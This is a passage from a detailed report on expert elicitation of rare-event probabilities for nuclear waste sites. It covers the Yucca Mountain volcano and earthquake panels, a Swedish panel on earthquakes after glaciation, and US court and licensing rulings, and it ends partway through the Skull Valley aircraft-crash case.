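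The smaller region contains nearly all the same volcanoes in half the area, so it gives a frequency more than 50% higher. Drawing the boundary tightly around the volcanoes raises the estimate for the repository if it lies inside the boundary and lowers it if it lies outside.

The experts' own trees had thousands of branches. Most of the experts let the eruption rate vary from place to place. Some divided the area into zones, each with its own rate. Others spread each past eruption's contribution to the rate over the surrounding land, so that it fell gradually with distance, or treated the volcanoes as an elliptical field, densest in the middle. The computer divided the area into squares one kilometre wide, multiplied the eruption rate in each by the chance that an eruption there would reach the repository, and added the results.

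To estimate that chance, the experts gave distributions for the length and direction of dikes. When the team represented eruptions as dikes, the combined mean hazard was 15 in a billion per year. The team also recalculated the hazard using the experts' eruption rates but treating each eruption as a point that hit the repository only if it fell within 250 metres of it. This gave a combined mean of 5.7 in a billion per year. Dikes are more realistic, but earlier published studies had mostly used points and enlarged the repository to compensate.

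### How one expert reached his answer

The signed summaries give the reasoning behind the weights. Coppersmith and Perman include the summary by George Walker, a University of Hawaii volcanologist whose final estimate was among the lower ones. He counted eruptions over the past 4.6 million years because a shorter period contained too few to give a meaningful rate, and over a longer period the style of volcanism had changed.

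Four cones in northern Crater Flat, all about a million years old, stand roughly in a line. A single dike could have fed all of them, or each could have erupted separately. Walker gave a 55% chance to four eruptions, 35% to three and 10% to one. Two of the cones, Red Cone and Black Cone, are 1.5 kilometres apart, which he thought was too far for one dike to step sideways between them. Black Cone also contains the mineral amphibole, which Red Cone lacks, and he took this as weak evidence for separate eruptions.

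He then allowed for magma that had risen but never reached the surface. He knew of no evidence for such events near Yucca Mountain, but they had happened elsewhere. At Rabaul in Papua New Guinea, for example, an earthquake swarm peaked in 1983 without an eruption. He multiplied his counts by factors from one to five, with a weighted average of 2.7. Without this step, his mean of 5.8 in a billion would have been about 2.1 in a billion.

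Walker's summary also shows that the experts' judgments were not entirely independent. He had not examined some of the volcanic centres closely enough to form his own view, and for two of them he relied mainly on a 1995 assessment by Crowe and colleagues. His weights for one of these, Thirsty Mesa, are identical to those Crowe gave as a panel member. This probably had little effect on the result, because the counts at distant centres mattered little. But the panel's agreement on those counts is weaker evidence than if each expert had made his own.

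### Ten answers

The table lists the experts' results from lowest to highest. Frequencies are in billionths per year, and each 90% interval comes from that expert's own tree.

| Expert | Period used (million years) | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 1 | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | 1 or 5 | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 |
| George Walker | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 |
| Mel Kuntz | 2, 5 or 11 | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 |
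| Bruce Crowe | 1, 5 or 9 | 11 | 0.74 to 35 |
| Richard Carlson | 1 or 5 | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Michael Sheridan | 5 | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Richard Fisher | 1 or 2 | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| William Hackett | 1, 5 or 10 | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
| George Thompson | 1 or 4 | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |

Thompson's mean is about 20 times Duffield's, although both had seen the same rocks and heard the same presentations. Duffield counted only the past million years and confined the volcanic activity to Crater Flat, with a sharp boundary between it and the ground near the repository. He gave a 99% chance that no eruption near the repository had gone undetected. In his model, magma could reach the waste almost only through a long dike starting in Crater Flat, so his estimate depended heavily on how long dikes can be.

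Thompson thought there was an even chance that there were as many hidden eruptions as known ones, which by itself raised his mean by half. He also assigned a tenth of the volcanic zone's eruption rate to a neighbouring zone that has recent faults but no known volcanoes of the relevant age.

Hackett's result depended on where he drew the boundary of the volcanic zone. He found similar eruption rates for the past one million and the past five million years, but only his zone for the longer period included the repository, so that period gave a higher frequency. Sheridan's mean was higher partly because he gave a 25% chance that the eruption at Lathrop Wells had not finished.

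The team had aimed from the start to weight the experts equally and decided that it had met the conditions for doing so. All the experts had the same data, and the team judged that they had evaluated the evidence instead of advocating for their own models. The experts also agreed to equal weights. The combined distribution has a mean of 15 in a billion per year and a 90% interval from 0.54 to 49 in a billion.

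Coppersmith and Perman attribute about one-third of the variance in this distribution to differences between experts and two-thirds to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. The largest source of that expressed uncertainty, at about 40%, was estimating a rate from very few eruptions. If geologists count four eruptions in a period, the long-run average for a period of that length could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 9.2. Adding experts would not narrow this range, because it comes from applying a standard statistical formula to the geological record. Uncertainty about how many eruptions each centre represents, which had caused much of the controversy in the field, contributed only about 11%.

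### Would another panel have agreed?

Coppersmith and Perman tested how much the result depended on the choice of experts. They recalculated it for every possible smaller panel drawn from the ten, from single experts to groups of nine, including all 252 groups of five. They found that the mean varied relatively little for groups of more than five.

That is true relative to the width of the combined distribution, but less so relative to the distance to the screening threshold. The five experts with the lowest estimates would give a mean of 6.5 in a billion, and the five with the highest would give 22.6 in a billion. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 25 have means below the threshold of 10 in a billion. The mean for a group of six or seven could also fall below it, but the mean for a group of eight or more could not.

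The team also used the bootstrap, which treats the existing sample as a stand-in for the whole population. A computer drew 1,000 new panels of ten at random from the real ten experts, with replacement, so an expert could appear in a panel more than once or not at all. Coppersmith and Perman conclude that they "would not expect to obtain a significantly different result" from repeating the entire study, because most of the uncertainty lies within each expert's assessment and not in the differences between experts.

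The explanation is only partly relevant to the screening decision. When experts have equal weights, the combined mean is the average of their means, so how much it would change from panel to panel depends on the spread of the ten means and not on the width of each expert's own range. The standard deviation of the ten means is about 10 in a billion, which gives their average a standard error of about 3 in a billion. The combined mean is about one and a half standard errors above the threshold. By a rough calculation from the ten means, about 7% of bootstrap panels would have a combined mean below the threshold.

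The 7% chance of a different outcome assumes that other qualified experts are, as a group, like these ten and go through the same process. The bootstrap cannot produce an expert with a mean above Thompson's or below Duffield's, and it cannot include the scientists who declined because of possible conflicts. It also repeats the effects of whatever the ten had in common, such as the organisers, the data package, the field guides and the four workshops. If the workshops had pulled everyone towards a mistaken view, every simulated panel would share it.

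Some evidence suggests that the panel covered less than the full range of opinion. The highest published estimate that EPA reported, one in a million per year, is about 20 times the top of the panel's 90% interval. That estimate may well be wrong, and the panel may have had good reasons to reject the assumptions behind it, but resampling the panel cannot show whether either is true.

The organisers also asked the experts whether they represented the wider informed community, and they said yes. Their answer is weak evidence, because people who have just agreed on a process are poorly placed to notice what it left out. A better test would be for a different team to select and question a second group of experts, with neither group seeing the other's results. That would have been expensive, and DOE did not do it for this study, although it later convened an updated panel with some new data.

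### Fifteen against a threshold of ten

The panel's mean of 15 in a billion per year was 1.5 times the screening threshold of 10 in a billion per year.

The method of combining the experts' estimates had made a large difference in the earthquake studies of the 1980s, but here it would not have changed the decision. The arithmetic mean of the ten individual means is about 15 in a billion, the geometric mean is about 11, and the median is 12.5. All three are above the threshold, though the geometric mean is above it by only 7%.

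The result is more sensitive to who was on the panel. Without Thompson, the arithmetic mean falls to 12.5 in a billion. Without Thompson and Hackett, it is 10.3, still just above the threshold. Removing either Sheridan or Fisher as well brings it below the threshold, to 9.2. Removing the three experts with the lowest estimates instead raises it to about 19. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on a single outlier, but removing three of the ten experts can reverse it.

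Six of the ten experts had means above the threshold and four had means below it, though Kuntz's mean, at 9.9 in a billion, was almost equal to it. Nine experts gave 90% intervals that included the threshold, but Duffield's ended below it, at 4.3 in a billion.

The combined interval runs from about a twentieth of the threshold to five times it. The upper end is 90 times the lower, so an excess of 50% over the threshold means little as a measurement. A geologist could not reasonably claim to have shown that the true frequency is 15 rather than 8. The decision depended on a small difference because the rule has a sharp cut-off and the estimate happened to fall near it. The relevant record contains a few dozen eruptions at most, so no practical amount of further study could have narrowed the range enough to put the frequency clearly above or below the threshold.

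The position is less arbitrary given that DOE, as the applicant, would have had to defend a frequency below the threshold in order to leave volcanoes out. Most of its own experts had put the mean above the threshold, and the evidence plainly did not support a lower figure. A combined mean of 9 in a billion would have been a harder case, because DOE could then have argued for leaving volcanoes out even though the experts still considered frequencies several times the threshold quite possible.

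A stricter rule could have let an applicant drop an event only if the upper end of the interval, not just the mean, was below the cut-off. Of the ten individual answers, only Duffield's would have met that test. The rule would require more modelling of very unlikely events, since an applicant that knew little about a hazard would almost always have to include it.

### What DOE then had to do

Because the mean was above the threshold, DOE could no longer leave volcanic disruption out of the performance assessment on grounds of probability. The rules also allowed DOE to exclude an event by showing that including it would not change the results significantly. But to show that, DOE would have had to work out what an eruption through the repository would do, which was most of the work that exclusion would have saved.

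DOE therefore had to build a volcanic scenario into the performance assessment. Analysts had to model how magma would damage the waste packages, how much radioactive material would get out, and how it would reach the person whose dose the rules required DOE to calculate. They then had to weight the resulting dose by the probability of the event, which was all the panel had supplied. Modeling the damage and release required other specialists and other evidence, because geologists who know how often basalt erupts in Nevada do not necessarily know how magma affects a steel container.

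Crossing the threshold required extra work, but it did not mean that the repository would fail the standard. The illustrative eruption described earlier gives a person 1,000 millirem a year from then on. At 15 in a billion per year, the chance that it has happened by year 10,000 is about one in 6,700, so it adds 0.15 millirem to the mean annual dose. That is 1% of the 15-millirem limit that EPA later set for the first 10,000 years. The added dose is proportional to the frequency, so a 50% error in the panel's answer would change it to about 0.08 or 0.23 millirem.

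At the screening stage, by contrast, a small change in the probability can decide whether the volcano's dose is counted at all. At 10.1 in a billion the volcano adds about 0.1 millirem in this example, but at 9.9 it could add nothing, because DOE could remove it from the model. If DOE wrongly drops the volcano, the regulator doesn't see its dose, while wrongly keeping it only costs DOE time and money. The panel's uncertain answer was therefore a better basis for including volcanoes than a similarly uncertain answer below the threshold would have been for leaving them out.

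The panel's figure also applied only to the next 10,000 years. Some experts discussed whether volcanic activity in the region was growing or fading, which would matter more over a million years, but the panel made no formal estimate for any longer period. At a constant 15 in a billion per year, the chance of magma cutting the repository is about 0.015% in 10,000 years and 1.5% in a million. After EPA extended the compliance period to a million years in 2008, anyone who used the 1996 figure for the later years had to assume that the rate would stay constant, which the panel had never been asked to judge.

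## Earthquake panels for very rare events, 1998 to 2013

The volcano panel estimated how often an event would happen, but for earthquakes DOE also needed to know how hard the ground would shake. In 1998 DOE finished a second large elicitation at Yucca Mountain. Six teams of three experts described the faults, how often each one moves, and how far the rock could slip along them. Seven other experts, working individually, estimated the shaking. The work took three years and was the first earthquake study to use the highest SSHAC level.

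Stepp, Wong and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement*, calculated the shaking at annual frequencies of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the levels engineers needed for design. The performance assessment had to cover much rarer shaking, so DOE's contractors later extended the same curves to the screening threshold of one in 100 million per year.

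### How the curves reached 13 metres per second

The seven experts gave a central estimate and a spread for the shaking that each size of earthquake would cause at each distance. Analysts then calculated, for any ground velocity *v*,

*annual frequency of shaking above v* = *earthquakes per year* × *share of them that shake the ground faster than v*,

and added up the results for all the possible earthquakes.

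Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013) give a simplified version in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, a US Geological Survey review. They assume that an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more strikes on one of two nearby faults once in 30,000 years. The median peak velocity in 125 close-range recordings of such earthquakes, adjusted to the rock at repository depth, is 0.125 metres per second. They fit the recordings with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, in which each standard deviation above the median doubles the velocity.

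The table extends this model to low frequencies and shows the effect of a slightly wider spread, in which each standard deviation multiplies the velocity by about 2.5. The last column gives the 1998 study's mean curve at repository depth. Velocities are in metres per second.

| Annual frequency | Share of earthquakes with stronger shaking | Velocity, spread of 2 | Velocity, spread of 2.5 | 1998 mean curve |
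|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.20 | about 1 |
| One in a million | 3% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| One in 10 million | 0.3% | 0.86 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| One in 100 million | 0.03% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 11 |

The wider spread raises the velocity by about a tenth at a frequency of one in 100,000 and doubles it at one in 100 million. A lognormal curve also has no upper limit, so at a low enough frequency it gives velocities that no rock could transmit.

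Disagreement among the experts raised the 1998 figures further. The mean curve averages many models, and at very low frequencies the models with the highest medians and widest spreads dominate the average. At frequencies below about one in a million per year, the mean lies above the 85th percentile of the curves. The simplified model leaves this disagreement out, so Hanks and colleagues compare it only with the 1998 median curve, which is also well above the simplified model's curve.

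At a probability of one in 100 million, the mean curve reached 13 metres per second (47 kilometres per hour). The acceleration at the same probability was 11 g, or 11 times that of a falling object. Both values are for the study's reference rock outcrop, where velocities are about a fifth higher than at repository depth. Nobody has recorded shaking that strong in an earthquake, and Hanks and colleagues report that most qualified seismologists consider it physically impossible. The experts never had to defend these values because the study did not assess upper limits.

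The extreme values mattered to the safety case because DOE's contractor, Bechtel SAIC, found that earthquakes damaged the waste packages and other engineered parts only at velocities with frequencies of one in a million or less. Its report, *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005), acknowledges that the mean estimates at those velocities were very sensitive to the tails. The performance assessment therefore relied on the part of the curves that the experts had examined least.

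### The strength of the rock

In 2003 DOE set up a committee of earth scientists to investigate. DOE then paid for five years of research at $1 million a year, and about 100 scientists attended each annual workshop.

The most direct check came from mechanics. When waves strain rock beyond its strength, it cracks or crushes and absorbs some of their energy, which limits how fast the ground can move. In *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) looked for that limit by simulating an earthquake close to the worst possible on the Solitario Canyon Fault, about a kilometre from the repository. In the simulation, the fault releases almost all its stress at once and slips 15 metres at the surface, more than twice the largest slip geologists have found for any earthquake of this type.

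From these simulations, Hanks and colleagues take 5.8 metres per second as the limit if the rock behaves elastically and 3.6 if it yields. The 1998 mean curve passes 3.6 metres per second at an annual probability of about three in 10 million. The median curve stays below that speed down to one in 100 million, so about half of the experts' models were compatible with the strength of the rock.

The physical limit on ground motion also depends on a model. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, found it sensitive to the shape of the fault at depth and the strength of the shallow rock. But about 20 scientists simulated simplified versions of the earthquake with different computer codes and got similar results. Their three-dimensional simulations gave about 0.6 times the velocity of the two-dimensional ones, which suggests that the two-dimensional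 limit is too high.

Hanks and colleagues reject cutting off every expert's distribution at two or three standard deviations, because they know of no analysis that justifies it. The stress released by 441 earthquakes around the world, for example, follows a lognormal curve to more than two standard deviations.

### Rocks that have not fallen

James Brune and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, have documented about 100 precariously balanced rocks on the mountain's west face. Shaking strong enough to topple a rock is likely to be rarer the longer the rock has stood. Geologists used isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock to estimate how long each rock had been precarious, and engineers used its shape to estimate how much shaking would overturn it.

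A rock nicknamed Matt Cubed has been precariously balanced for an estimated 50,000 to 70,000 years. Hanks and colleagues calculate that the 1998 mean curve would have to be 21 to 30 times lower for the rock to have even a 5% chance of surviving that long. The 1998 curve therefore implies that earthquake shaking should topple the rock about once every 800 years.

A search for standing rocks can't show how many others have fallen, but fallen boulders can last hundreds of thousands of years on the slopes below. The geologists found less than half the volume of boulders there that ordinary erosion should have supplied in 100,000 years. An underground nuclear test about 50 kilometres to the north brought down 2 to 4 metres of cliff face at once, which is as far as Yucca Mountain's cliffs retreat in 200,000 to 400,000 years.

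The ages are the weakest part of this evidence. If the rocks became precarious only 15,000 years ago, which Hanks and colleagues treat as an absolute minimum, much of the conflict with the 1998 curve disappears.

The balanced rocks provide a check at annual frequencies between about one in 5,000 and one in 100,000, much closer to the range the study was meant for. Hanks and colleagues conclude that the 1998 mean was too high there as well, so the problem extended beyond the tails. They explain this mainly by data collected after the study. Instruments recorded several large earthquakes at close range, including those in Turkey and Taiwan in 1999, and the median shaking was weaker than equations from the mid-1990s had predicted. DOE did not repeat the elicitation with the new data.

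### DOE's cap

DOE had changed its numbers long before the review came out. In February 2005 Bechtel SAIC set an upper limit on the estimated shaking, using evidence from the rock where DOE planned to dig most of the waste tunnels. Gas bubbles left cavities in this rock as it cooled 12.8 million years ago, and the cavities weaken it. Violent shaking should have opened long cracks between them, but geologists who mapped the existing tunnels found none.

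Laboratory tests showed how much strain would break the rock, and a model converted that strain into velocity. The resulting limits were 1.0 to 2.3 metres per second for rock at the weaker end of the plausible range and 1.8 to 4.9 for rock at the stronger end. The contractor combined these limits with the 1998 curve to make eight capped curves, then averaged them with equal weights. With the averaged curve, the performance assessment could no longer sample velocities near 11 metres per second.

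The cap changed only how strong the shaking in the performance assessment could be. DOE left the experts' answers unchanged and kept its earlier simulations of how waste packages respond to shaking, although the contractor considered some of the simulated earthquakes unrealistic.

The contractor admitted that it did not have enough data to prove that the excluded shaking was rarer than one in 100 million per year. If such shaking happened once every 10 million years on average, ten times the threshold frequency, there would still be a 28% chance of finding no trace of it in rock 12.8 million years old. The contractor argued that the Solitario Canyon Fault had produced tens to hundreds of large earthquakes in that time, so extreme shaking would have happened by now if it were possible. But if only one large earthquake in 1,000 causes such shaking, a few hundred earthquakes could easily pass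 without it. The undamaged cavities show that extreme shaking is rare, but DOE needed the calculations of rock strength to show that some of it is impossible. Those calculations rule out 11 metres per second but allow some of the velocities that the cap removed.

Scientists can thus use physics and geology to test the extremes of an elicited distribution even when nobody can check its centre. Seismologists could reject 13 metres per second without knowing the true frequency of shaking at 1 metre per second. Yucca Mountain was a favourable case because rock has measurable strength and the desert has preserved a very old landscape. No comparable physical limit would help the volcano panel decide whether the annual probability of an eruption is 5 or 15 in a billion.

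These checks can also show only that a hazard curve is too high, not that it is too low. Hanks and colleagues point out that a standing rock compatible with the curve does not show that the curve is high enough. A panel that had badly underestimated the shaking would have passed every one of these tests. Trenches across the faults, which record slips over roughly the past 100,000 years, could reveal that a panel had underestimated how often earthquakes occur, but not how strongly they shake the ground.

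### A Swedish panel on earthquakes after the ice

Sweden had to consider a hazard with even less direct evidence. An ice sheet will probably cover the country again while its buried waste is still dangerous, and the changing weight of the ice may set off earthquakes. In November 2004 the Swedish Radiation Protection Authority proposed an expert elicitation. Hora and Jensen (2005), in *Expert Panel Elicitation of Seismicity Following Glaciation in Sweden*, report that the authority ran it with the nuclear inspectorate and that the two agencies shared the cost with SKB, the company that would build the repository. The agencies set it up as research, separate from licensing, whereas at Yucca Mountain the applicant had run the panels to support its own case.

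Stephen Hora, who had helped run the WIPP panels, led the elicitation. The organisers invited 23 Swedish organisations to nominate experts, got few names, and added more themselves. Four professors then chose five of the 16 candidates.

The panel estimated how many earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more would strike within 100 kilometres of two candidate sites, Forsmark and Oskarshamn, during a glacial cycle of about 100,000 years like the last one. The organisers had also wanted to know how far such an earthquake would shift fractures inside a repository, which would affect the waste canisters more directly. They dropped that question because the experts had only five days of paid work between meetings.

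| Expert | Main basis | Forsmark, median | Oskarshamn, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilmar Bungum | Earthquake rates from Lapland | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Björn Lund | Present earthquakes and Lambeck's stresses | 7 | 4.5 |
| John Adams | Four sets of earthquake records | 12 | 12 |
| James Dieterich | Mechanical model with Lambeck's stresses | 24 | 42 |
| Kurt Lambeck | Stress from the weight of the ice | 0.3 to 0.9 | 17 to 52 |

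Lambeck gave figures only for earthquakes of magnitude 7.6 or more. The organisers converted them using four plausible ratios of small to large earthquakes, so his entries are ranges of best estimates. They averaged the other four distributions with equal weights. The combined median was about 12 earthquakes at Forsmark and slightly more at Oskarshamn, or about 0.1 within 10 kilometres of either site, which is roughly one in a million per year.

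Hora and Jensen call the spread between the experts "unusually narrow" and say that Lambeck's values agree well with the others. That is true for Oskarshamn, but at Forsmark, the site SKB later chose, his best estimates are 6 to 80 times lower than the other experts' medians. Including his estimates would have lowered the combined median there from 12 to about 7, which still rounds to 0.1 within 10 kilometres. The agreement is also less impressive because Lund and Dieterich both started from Lambeck's stress calculations.

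The organisers paid little attention to the ends of the distributions. They cut off Bungum's lognormal curve at what they describe as three standard deviations, the kind of cut-off that Hanks and colleagues would later reject. They seem to have miscalculated the cut-off. Each standard deviation multiplies his frequency by 2.9, so three above the median of 5.1 give about 130 earthquakes, but the report has 374. After the meeting, Lund decided that he could not tell the sites apart, and Bungum questioned the probabilities attached to his figures. Hora and Jensen made no changes because neither point would have affected the result much.

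Geologists could test the upper end of the estimates against the landscape. Adams and Lund both allowed for up to 200 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more near Forsmark. Typically about one in ten of these would be of magnitude 7 or more, which makes about 20. Earthquakes that large usually break the surface, and some of the scars from the end of the last ice age should still be there. But lowering the median from 12 to 7 would mean only about half an earthquake fewer of that size in 100,000 years, a difference no survey could detect.

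Hora and Jensen left it to others to judge what the result meant for safety. SKB applied to build the repository in 2011. *Workshop on Seismology* (Stephansson, Sonnerfelt and colleagues, 2012), a report for the new Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, included a short review of the elicitation. The review was not fully independent, since Bungum had been on the panel and Ove Stephansson had helped choose its members. The Swedish government licensed the repository in January 2022. SKB has continued to study the question with physical models. Schmidt and Lund (2025) simulated the stresses under Forsmark for two past glaciations and three possible future ones, using five models of the Earth's interior for each ice sheet. Björn Lund had served on the 2005 panel.

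## What courts and licensing boards have required, 1983 to 2025

When someone sues over a nuclear rule, federal judges ask whether the agency stayed within the law and gave adequate reasons, not whether its probability is correct. An NRC licensing board hears the witnesses itself and decides whether the applicant has proved its case, so it can reject an expert estimate that could survive a lawsuit.

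### A repository that never leaks

In the 1970s the government was licensing reactors with nowhere to put their waste permanently. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, so every reactor licence raised the question of what the reactor's waste might do thousands of years later. The NRC answered the question for all reactors at once in a table of environmental effects, Table S-3, which licensing boards had to use. The final version, from 1979, assumed that nothing would escape from a sealed repository, although the NRC acknowledged a remote possibility that water would get in and dissolve the waste.

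The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for it in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* because the table kept boards from considering how uncertain long-term isolation was. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983). The justices noted that the zero was one figure in a larger table and was used only to decide whether to license a particular reactor. The NRC had also summarised the main uncertainties, judged the chance of intrusion small, and found that the evidence, on balance, suggested a suitable site existed. The Court asked only whether the NRC had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice.

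So an agency may rely on an unquantified judgment that a far-future event is unlikely, at least when the agency discloses its doubts and the judgment has little effect on the decision. The case gives much weaker support to an applicant seeking to open a repository, because the chance of a leak is then the main issue.

### The same 10,000 years, upheld and struck down

Four years later, a federal appeals court in Boston reviewed EPA's 1985 standard in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The judges rejected Minnesota's argument that EPA had no scientific basis for a 10,000-year compliance period. EPA had explained that a shorter period would make the long-term risk look deceptively low, and that major geological changes would make a longer one unpredictable. Its scientific advisers had said that analysts could extend their risk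 assessments to 10,000 years "with reasonable confidence". The judges cited *Baltimore Gas*, in which the Supreme Court had said that courts must be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific decisions "at the frontiers of science".

Minnesota also challenged the rule that DOE need only show a "reasonable expectation" of compliance. The judges replied that it would be irrational to demand proof that is scientifically impossible to obtain. In its comments on a draft of the standard, the NRC had also warned EPA that no statistical analysis could accurately quantify the probabilities of events at a particular site.

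The First Circuit did send back EPA's separate limit on the dose to any one person, which applied for only 1,000 years. EPA had argued that compliance over a much longer period would be hard to demonstrate. But it had also admitted that better engineered barriers, such as copper canisters, could keep doses within the limit for 10,000 years, and it had rejected them because they would bring little benefit to the population as a whole. The court pointed out that EPA had written this limit to protect individuals near the site, so the population's risk was irrelevant. The judges said that 1,000 years might be defensible, but not for the reasons EPA had given.

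Congress required EPA's standard for Yucca Mountain to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. EPA kept a 10,000-year compliance period even though the Academy's committee had advised judging the repository at the time of greatest risk. EPA argued that computer models could not give meaningful results over hundreds of thousands of years, that it used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, and that many other countries used the same period.

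Nevada and several environmental groups challenged the rule in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). They first had to show that the rule harmed somebody, although radioactive material might not reach anyone for thousands of years. They relied on Ed Goedhart, who lived and worked 18 miles from the mountain. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the plan to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste next to his community was already a sufficient harm.

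The judges found the words "based upon and consistent with" ambiguous. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which then governed such cases, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. They held EPA's reading unreasonable because the agency had chosen a limit that the Academy had expressly rejected. They wrote that "this might be a very different case" if EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons. They told EPA to issue a standard consistent with the Academy's advice or ask Congress for permission to depart from it.

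Courts upheld a 10,000-year limit in 1987 and struck one down in 2004, but the difference did not come from the judges' own findings about geology. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit enforced a law that tied EPA to the advice of a particular group of experts, who had said that analysts could predict a repository's behaviour for a million years. The court did not itself rule that such predictions were possible. Without that law, EPA's doubts about the models might well have been enough to justify the limit.

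### A limit for a million years

EPA responded in 2008 with a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. In 2005 it had proposed 350 millirem a year for the later period.

The standard also reduces what DOE has to predict after year 10,000. DOE carries forward the events and processes it included for the first 10,000 years. It may represent the later climate by a constant amount of extra water flowing through the repository, as specified by the NRC, and it may limit its volcanic analysis to events that cut directly into the repository. These rules remove some of the guesswork that EPA had said made a million-year standard unworkable, but they make the calculation only partly a forecast.

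In the eruption example used earlier, EPA's choice of the higher limit matters more than the difference between most of the experts on the 1996 panel. Suppose the eruption keeps giving a person 1,000 millirem a year for the whole period. At the panel's frequency, it has about a 1.5% chance of happening within a million years, so by the end it adds about 15 millirem to the mean annual dose. That would be almost the whole limit if EPA had kept 15 millirem throughout, but it is only about a seventh of 100 millirem.

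### What if nobody builds a repository?

The NRC had to license and relicense reactors while Yucca Mountain was stalled, so it issued general findings that the waste would be safe until a repository opened. In 1984 it predicted that a repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, and in 1990 it changed the date to 2025. In 2010, after DOE had tried to withdraw its application, the NRC dropped the date and said a repository would be available "when necessary".

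Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups sued the NRC in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), and Chief Judge Sentelle wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Under NEPA, an agency must consider both the probability of a harmful event and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the event is so unlikely as to be "remote and speculative". The NRC had found "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open in time, which the judges called "a far cry" from finding that failure was a remote possibility. The NRC therefore had to study what would happen if the country never built a repository.

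The NRC pointed to Table S-3, which the Supreme Court had approved in 1983. Sentelle replied that the table is based on the assumption that a repository exists, so it cannot describe the effects of not having one. The ruling leaves *Baltimore Gas* intact. An agency that has weighed the doubts can still assume that a repository will work, but it can't use that assumption to avoid considering what happens without one.

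Under the decision, an agency must analyse the consequences of a failure unless it gives a tiny probability that the failure will happen. The phrase "reasonable assurance" gives no such probability, since it could mean a 1% chance of failure or a 20% chance.

The NRC then wrote a full environmental impact statement, which included the case where no repository ever opens. New York and others sued again, arguing that the statement relied on unreasonable assumptions. In *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld the statement. The NRC had assumed that operators would move the fuel out of cooling pools within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life, that the storage casks would be replaced every 100 years, and that institutions would look after the fuel indefinitely. All four of WIPP's teams of experts on future societies had doubted that government control of a single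 site would last 10,000 years. But the judges deferred to the NRC's assumptions as predictions and did not have to decide whether the assumptions were likely to come true.

### Less deference on statutes, more on predictions

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the words are ambiguous. They still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially.

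EPA would very probably lose the 2004 case again, since it lost even under *Chevron*, which was more generous to agencies. The end of *Chevron* matters more to an agency whose reading of its statute is reasonable but not the best, because *Chevron* would have protected that reading. For example, if a law told a regulator to refuse licences for "unreasonable risk", a court would decide what kinds of risk the phrase covers. The agency would still largely decide whether a given system poses such a risk, particularly if Congress had clearly left that judgment to it.

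*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the agency that approved the line for not studying the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agency didn't have to study separate projects and that judges owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. Quoting *Baltimore Gas*, it said courts must be at their "most deferential" when reviewing an agency's speculative and predictive judgments. It also said that a flaw in an environmental study does not necessarily justify cancelling the agency's decision.

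A court today might rule on waste storage as the judges did in 2012. Spent fuel is a direct product of the reactor that the NRC is licensing, unlike the oil wells in Utah, so the holding about separate projects does not clearly apply to it. The 2012 judges also objected that the NRC had not considered the consequences at all, which is harder to excuse as a judgment call. But the court might now give the NRC more benefit of the doubt, and might leave the rule in force while the agency corrected the study.

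In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court also limited who can challenge a licence in court. It held that Texas and a landowner could not sue over a licence for a spent-fuel storage site because the NRC had not admitted them as parties to the licensing proceeding. Anyone who wants to contest an expert's probability in a licence application therefore has to do so at the NRC, which makes the licensing boards' treatment of experts especially important.

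### Would the pilot steer away?

A board had to weigh an expert probability directly in the case of Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of electric utilities. In 1997 it applied to store spent fuel above ground on a Goshute Indian reservation in Utah's Skull Valley, about 50 miles from Salt Lake City. Up to 4,000 casks would stand under an airway that F-16 jets used on their way to a training range. Utah opposed the plan, partly because a jet might crash into the casks.

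The Commission ruled that the consortium could ignore any accident with an annual probability below one in a million. The cut-off for nuclear power plants is one in ten million, but the Commission reasoned that an accident at a storage site would do less harm. To estimate the probability *P* of a crash, the NRC staff's standard formula is

*P* = *C* × *N* × *A* / *w*,

where *C* is the crash rate per mile flown, *N* the number of flights a year, *A* the effective area of the site and *w* the width of the airway. The board's result was more than four times the cut-off.

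The consortium wanted to multiply this by a fifth factor, *R*, the chance that the pilot of a crashing jet would fail to steer it away from the site before ejecting. Its witnesses were three retired senior Air Force officers. They estimated that a pilot would still have control of the aircraft in 90% of such emergencies, and would then avoid the site 95% of the time:

*R* = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145.

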